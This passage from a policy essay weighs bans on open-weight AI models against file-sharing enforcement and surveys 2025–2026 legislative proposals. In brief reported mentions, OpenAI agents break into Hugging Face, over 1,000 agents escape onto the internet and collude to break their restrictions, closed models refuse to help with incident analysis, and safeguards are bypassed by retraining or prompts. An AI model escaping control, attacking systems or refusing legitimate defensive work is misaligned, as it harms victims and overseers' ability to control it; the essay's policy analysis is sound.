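The value of q also depends on the model. It may be practically zero for a weak model and could rise as models improve. Ding and Anderson quote Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, as saying that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, will reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". Built-in safeguards do not lower q much for a determined person. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, notes that users can bypass them with further training or specially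 designed prompts.

### When the dangerous holders keep their copies

The formula probably overstates how well enforcement would work, because it assumes that the people who delete the model are as dangerous as those who keep it. A person planning a mass killing already faces life in prison or death, so a fine for possessing a file adds almost nothing to the risk. They also have a strong reason to stay offline and hide their copy. The file sharers who ignored the most warnings or moved to services that investigators couldn't monitor were also the most committed.

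Suppose that 10 of the 100,000 holders each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the other 99,990 have none. The average chance per person is still 1 in 100,000, and the total risk is 65 percent, close to the 63 percent in the simple formula. The effect of enforcement now depends almost entirely on how many of those 10 people obey.

| Who deletes the model | Dangerous holders left | Chance of catastrophe |
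|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 65% |
| 90,000 people, including 9 of the 10 dangerous ones | 1 | 10% |
| 90,000 people, including 3 of the 10 dangerous ones | 7 | 52% |
| 90,000 people, all of them harmless | 10 | 65% |

In the last case, the government has persuaded 90 percent of holders to give up the model and gained no safety. The real effect would probably fall between the extremes. Some potential attackers are impulsive or poorly organised, and may never look for a model beyond ordinary websites. The file-sharing studies cannot show how many attackers are like this, because almost none of the people in them were dangerous. Ding and Anderson report that hackers like open-weight models because they can run them locally and change their settings, but this does not show whether a ban would make any of them stop.

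A ban on possession could also help by letting the police arrest someone before an attack. If they found the model while investigating a person for other reasons, they could charge that person without proving a plan. They would still have to find the right suspect by ordinary detective work. In this example, arresting three of the ten dangerous holders would reduce the risk from 65 to 52 percent, the same as persuading three of them to delete the model, and would not require contacting any of the 99,990 others.

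### Where partial deterrence would still matter

Common forms of misuse are more like music copying. In fraud, harassment and the making of fake sexual images of real people, each offender harms a limited number of victims, and the total harm grows with the number of offenders. If 10,000 people used a model to steal an average of $5,000 each per year, deterring 3,000 of them would save victims $15 million a year, provided those 3,000 had been stealing as much on average as the rest. That might not be true here either, since professional fraudsters are probably harder to deter than occasional ones, but deterrence would still prevent some of the losses.

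Businesses would probably obey a ban more readily than individuals, because a company has a known address, accounts, insurers and employees who may report it, and it can usually buy another model. Much of the use of open models runs through companies. On OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to models hosted elsewhere, Chinese labs handled more than 45 percent of the weekly volume by April 2026, according to the Manhattan Institute. A rule against offering a particular model commercially could therefore stop a lot of use without identifying people who use it at home.

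That would be useful if the aim were to keep a model out of hospitals or government offices, or to reduce its developer's influence. It would do less against an attacker with a private copy, and it would hurt the people who defend against attacks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help in analysing the intrusion. Its staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own servers. If it had been illegal to hold that model, a law-abiding company would have had to manage without it.

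## Current proposals on open-weight models and whom they would punish

By late 2026 the United States had not banned companies or individuals from using Chinese open-weight models, so anyone could still download GLM-5.2 and run it at home. Lawmakers and officials have proposed several restrictions since early 2025. Some could apply to individuals who download a model, but most would apply to companies, which a government can identify without tracing an IP address.

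| Proposal | Main target | What it would do | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Hawley's bill on Chinese AI (January 2025) | Importers, perhaps including people who download a model | Prohibit imports of Chinese AI technology | No action since its introduction, as of July 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Developers, and reportedly anyone who acquires or distributes a banned system | Prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development | In committee |
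| China's draft export controls (October 2026) | Chinese developers | Require approval to export some advanced models | Public consultation until 15 November 2026 |
| Trump administration's disclosure plan (reported November 2026) | Companies that use Chinese models | Make them say so on their websites | Under discussion |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts (late 2026) | Developers of advanced models | Let a regulator test models and block dangerous ones | Two bills and a discussion draft |

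### Downloading a model under Hawley's bill

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced his bill on 29 January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. His Senate office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* states his aim as American economic superiority, not preventing a catastrophe.

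The U.S. Senate bill *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would ban the import of AI technology "developed or produced in the People's Republic of China", starting 180 days after it became law. Its definition of technology includes software made for AI, which very probably covers model weights.

Whether downloading counts as importing is less certain. The bill takes its definition of "export" from existing law but does not define "importation". Someone who downloads a model from a server abroad brings a new copy into the country, and a court could well call that importing. If the server is in the United States, somebody else has already imported the copy. People downloading a model usually don't know where the server is.

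In 2015 a federal appeals court held that a trade law against importing infringing "articles" covered physical goods and not digital files. Hawley's bill covers "technology or intellectual property", which is harder to limit to physical goods. The Commerce Department would have 90 days to write regulations, which could settle whether the bill covers digital files.

The bill's penalties for importing come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Unintentional violators can still owe a civil penalty of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Since an open-weight model is free, the $300,000 limit would apply. That is twice the most a jury can award for one song, and close to the fine needed to deter ten million holders in the earlier example.

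Another part of the bill would prohibit Americans and permanent residents from intentionally transferring "information relating to research" on AI directly from a Chinese company or university. Hawley's office described this part as a ban on research with Chinese companies, but a prosecutor might argue that it also covers published weights. An individual could be fined up to $1 million and lose any federal licence, grant or public benefit. The offence would also become grounds for deporting a permanent resident.

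The bill does not prohibit possessing a model, so under its import ban anyone could download Chinese models during the first 180 days and keep them afterwards. *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act*, a page in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, listed no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction. Like every bill before the current Congress, this one will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

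### Acquiring a banned system

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses people across many kinds of mental work or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause the development of other advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

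Accounts of the bill differ on whether it covers people who obtain a banned system. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, states that no person or entity may "develop or deploy" one. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses the same two verbs. But Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill would prohibit "developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing" such systems.

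The longer list is probably right. Tom's Guide includes details missing from the summary, such as prison for "unaffiliated individuals" who recklessly break the law, which suggests that its account draws on the bill's text. Acquiring a system would normally include downloading its weights. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known serious risk, so a person who knowingly downloaded a banned system could face up to 20 years in prison, but someone who did not know what the file was probably would not.

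An offence of acquiring model weights would be easier to prove than an offence of possessing them. Prosecutors can use a hosting site's log to show that an account downloaded a file after the law took effect, and deleting the file later would be no defence. Investigators would still have to establish who was using the account.

None of these accounts mentions a ban on merely holding a copy. But the new department could order dangerous systems to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, and would supervise the destruction of superintelligence. If it could give such orders to private individuals, someone who had obtained a model lawfully might later have to destroy it, and the department would have the same difficulty finding people who keep a file offline.

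The bill would not automatically ban today's chatbots, but its reach depends on definitions that also differ between the accounts. In the summary, the bill covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, but in the press release it covers only those that exceed human abilities across most tasks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions.

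The summary also covers a system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the prohibited level. This would matter most for open weights, because users can retrain them after release. A developer could therefore break the law by releasing a model that was below the limit at the time.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the bill faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

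### Possessing a model made for abuse

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contained an offence of possessing, making or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence was five years.

The offence depends on why someone made or adapted the tool. It covers an image model retrained on abuse images but not a general-purpose one, although an offender could misuse that too. Very few people would have a lawful reason to hold the retrained version, so a conviction would rarely punish someone who meant no harm. A ban on a capable general-purpose model would lack this advantage, since most holders would be using it for ordinary work.

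Police would probably find these tools the way they find the images, by searching the computers of people they already suspect. The offence can therefore be useful without anyone monitoring downloads, but police are unlikely to find holders they have no other reason to investigate.

### Companies that use Chinese models

The Trump administration has generally opposed new AI regulation. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open-weight models, and Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. But officials were worried about the spread of Chinese models. In November, Reuters (via Hindustan Times) reported that the Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed requiring American companies that use Chinese models to disclose this on their websites.

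The officials wanted to discourage companies from using the models but avoid restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule. Until then the government had accused Chinese companies of copying American models but had not punished them.

Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service. The company told Reuters that it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs its few Chinese ones through approved U.S. providers, which keep the data separate. This addresses the fear that customers' data could reach China, but Representative John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, said that risks remain even when companies run the models on their own infrastructure.

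Moolenaar and another committee chair had already written to the delivery company DoorDash, Airbnb and Anysphere, whose programming tool Cursor uses a model built on a version of the Chinese model Kimi. Reuters found in September that a federal website was also using a Chinese model, made by Alibaba, to help people search proposed regulations.

The disclosure plan would rely on embarrassment, as Strike 3's settlements partly do, but nobody would have to match an IP address to a person. It would not affect people who use the models at home.

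It might not change much in business either. American companies choose Chinese models because these models perform well enough and cost less than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and customers may not care which model answers their questions. NBC's withdrawal from iTunes showed that the availability of legal sources measurably affected piracy. By analogy, cheap American open-weight models could reduce the use of Chinese ones without any penalty. Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam are already available.

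### Hosting sites

Stopping a model from spreading would be easier at a hosting site such as Hugging Face than on users' computers, but none of the proposals in the table is aimed mainly at such sites. A ban on distributing prohibited systems would still cover them. Under Hawley's bill, a site would probably count as an importer if it copied a Chinese model from abroad onto American servers.

The Supreme Court's ruling for Cox would give little protection to a site that supplied a banned model. The ruling limited a company's liability for its customers' copyright infringement, but the site would be breaking the law itself.

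When Napster closed, its users moved to networks without a central index. Removing a model from Hugging Face could similarly move it to BitTorrent, where LLaMA also circulated. Users would then have to find the file and decide whether to trust it, which would put off some casual users and businesses.

### Developers

China's draft export controls would apply before a model leaves the country. Shivam reports that the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed changes covering 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The changes would cover core technology for models that are trained on important Chinese data or meet certain technical thresholds. These thresholds include two trillion parameters, 10^26 calculations during training, and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Foreign customers could still use the models through websites and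 apps.

It is unclear how much this would restrict open weights. A ministry spokesperson told the South China Morning Post that open-source technology would receive immediate clearance once the exporter filed. If clearance is automatic, the rule would mainly give Beijing a list of releases, but if officials can refuse it, they could keep China's strongest models from foreign users. Alex Colville, who studies Chinese AI at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said the meaning of the process was unclear.

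The American bills of late 2026 would act at the same stage. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three similarly structured ones: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before every release of an advanced model.

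Under an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, anyone who deployed an advanced system without complying with a federal testing programme would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. A company selling a closed model could stop the fines by switching the model off, but a company that had published the weights could not withdraw them and might go on owing money until the regulator accepted another remedy, such as late testing. This would give developers a strong reason to test before publishing.

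Governments can also restrict a closed model after its release. In June 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 model. Such an order has to go to only one company, because that company holds the weights.

### The case for restricting release

The main argument for restriction is that some future models will be able to help cause a catastrophe, and that a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. Sanders has warned of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. A government that wrongly delays a safe model can allow its release later, but it cannot undo the release of a dangerous one.

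Suppose that six months of testing would cost users $500 million in lost benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Testing is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe ($500 million divided by $1 trillion). These figures are invented, but by the same calculation testing is worthwhile whenever the possible loss is large enough. The case for testing is much weaker if people can already do the same harm with public models, because testing a new model would prevent very little.

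Some of the examples that supporters give do not concern open weights. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, cites more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet in July and worked together to break their restrictions. Those agents ran on models that OpenAI kept to itself, so the incident is evidence for controlling the laboratories. The press release also mentions the use of AI to create new viruses, which is more relevant to open weights because a person could attempt it with a private copy.

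Supporters of the bill include employees of companies it would constrain. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely lead to a catastrophe for humanity. Both were arguing against the immediate commercial interest of their employers, which earn money from advanced models.

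A ban limited to Chinese or open-weight models would benefit OpenAI and Anthropic by removing cheaper competitors. The safety argument for such a ban could still be right, but the benefit to these companies is a reason to ask whether a proposed rule would also apply to equally capable closed models.

The record of enforcement against file sharers supports restricting models before release more than punishing people afterwards. Lawsuits and warnings reduced sharing for a time at best, and the most committed users kept going. Before a developer publishes its weights, enforcement involves only one company and one set of files. But a rule on release would not prevent leaks like LLaMA's.

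A national rule also leaves foreign developers free to publish. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement. China's draft shows that Beijing is also willing to control exports of its strongest models, although its stated reasons concern national security and sensitive technology.

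### The case against

Many opponents would rather punish harmful conduct than restrict software. Fraud, hacking and making weapons are already crimes, whatever tools the offender uses, and the great majority of people who download a model do nothing wrong. The industry letter that Microsoft published in 2026 defends open-weight models. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia announced in July with Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and others, argues that security teams need models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. Hugging Face needed such a model when closed models refused to help it analyse the July attack.

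These companies also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft rents out servers, and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. Their interest makes independent evidence about the benefits more valuable, though it does not disprove the argument.

Punishing conduct works best when victims notice and complain. A person who loses money to fraud can report it, and the police can start from the payment. The record labels had no such reports, so they had to monitor the networks and identify subscribers even though they mostly acted against conduct, in this case uploading. Punishment after the event also works poorly against an engineered epidemic, because the offender may be dead or may not care. Opponents of restricting model weights therefore have a stronger case on fraud than on mass killing.

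The objection to monitoring households is strongest against bans on possession, because finding private copies would require searching people's computers. La Quadrature du Net fought the French warnings, which were much less intrusive, and won limits on them. The objection does not apply to a rule that developers test a model before publishing it, because such a rule requires no information about users.

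### Power in a few companies

Advocates on both sides say they oppose concentrated power. Sanders said the future of humanity cannot be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence* that Meta wanted to bring superintelligence to everyone and that others in the industry wanted to direct it centrally. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it loses less by giving models away than companies that depend on selling access to theirs.

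The two men worry about different kinds of power. Sanders objects to companies deciding for everyone else whether to build dangerous systems, and his bill would stop the large laboratories too. Open weights would not remove that power, because only a few organisations can afford to train the strongest models. But unlike customers of a closed model, users of open weights can keep using their copy if the developer raises its prices, changes the model or cuts them off.

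Concentration is therefore a stronger objection to rules that restrict only open models than to a ban that also covers closed ones. For licensing, the strength of the objection falls between the two. A large company can afford the approval process more easily than a university or a start-up, although this matters less if the rules apply only above a high threshold. Training a model with 10^26 calculations probably costs tens of millions of dollars, and a developer with that much money can usually pay for tests. Smaller teams would be affected mainly if the rules also covered people who modify a large model someone else trained.

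Supporters of closed models also face the problem that holding a licence does not make a company safe. OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face, is one of the best-funded laboratories in the world. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for pressing Congress to act but did not endorse their ban, saying that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right".
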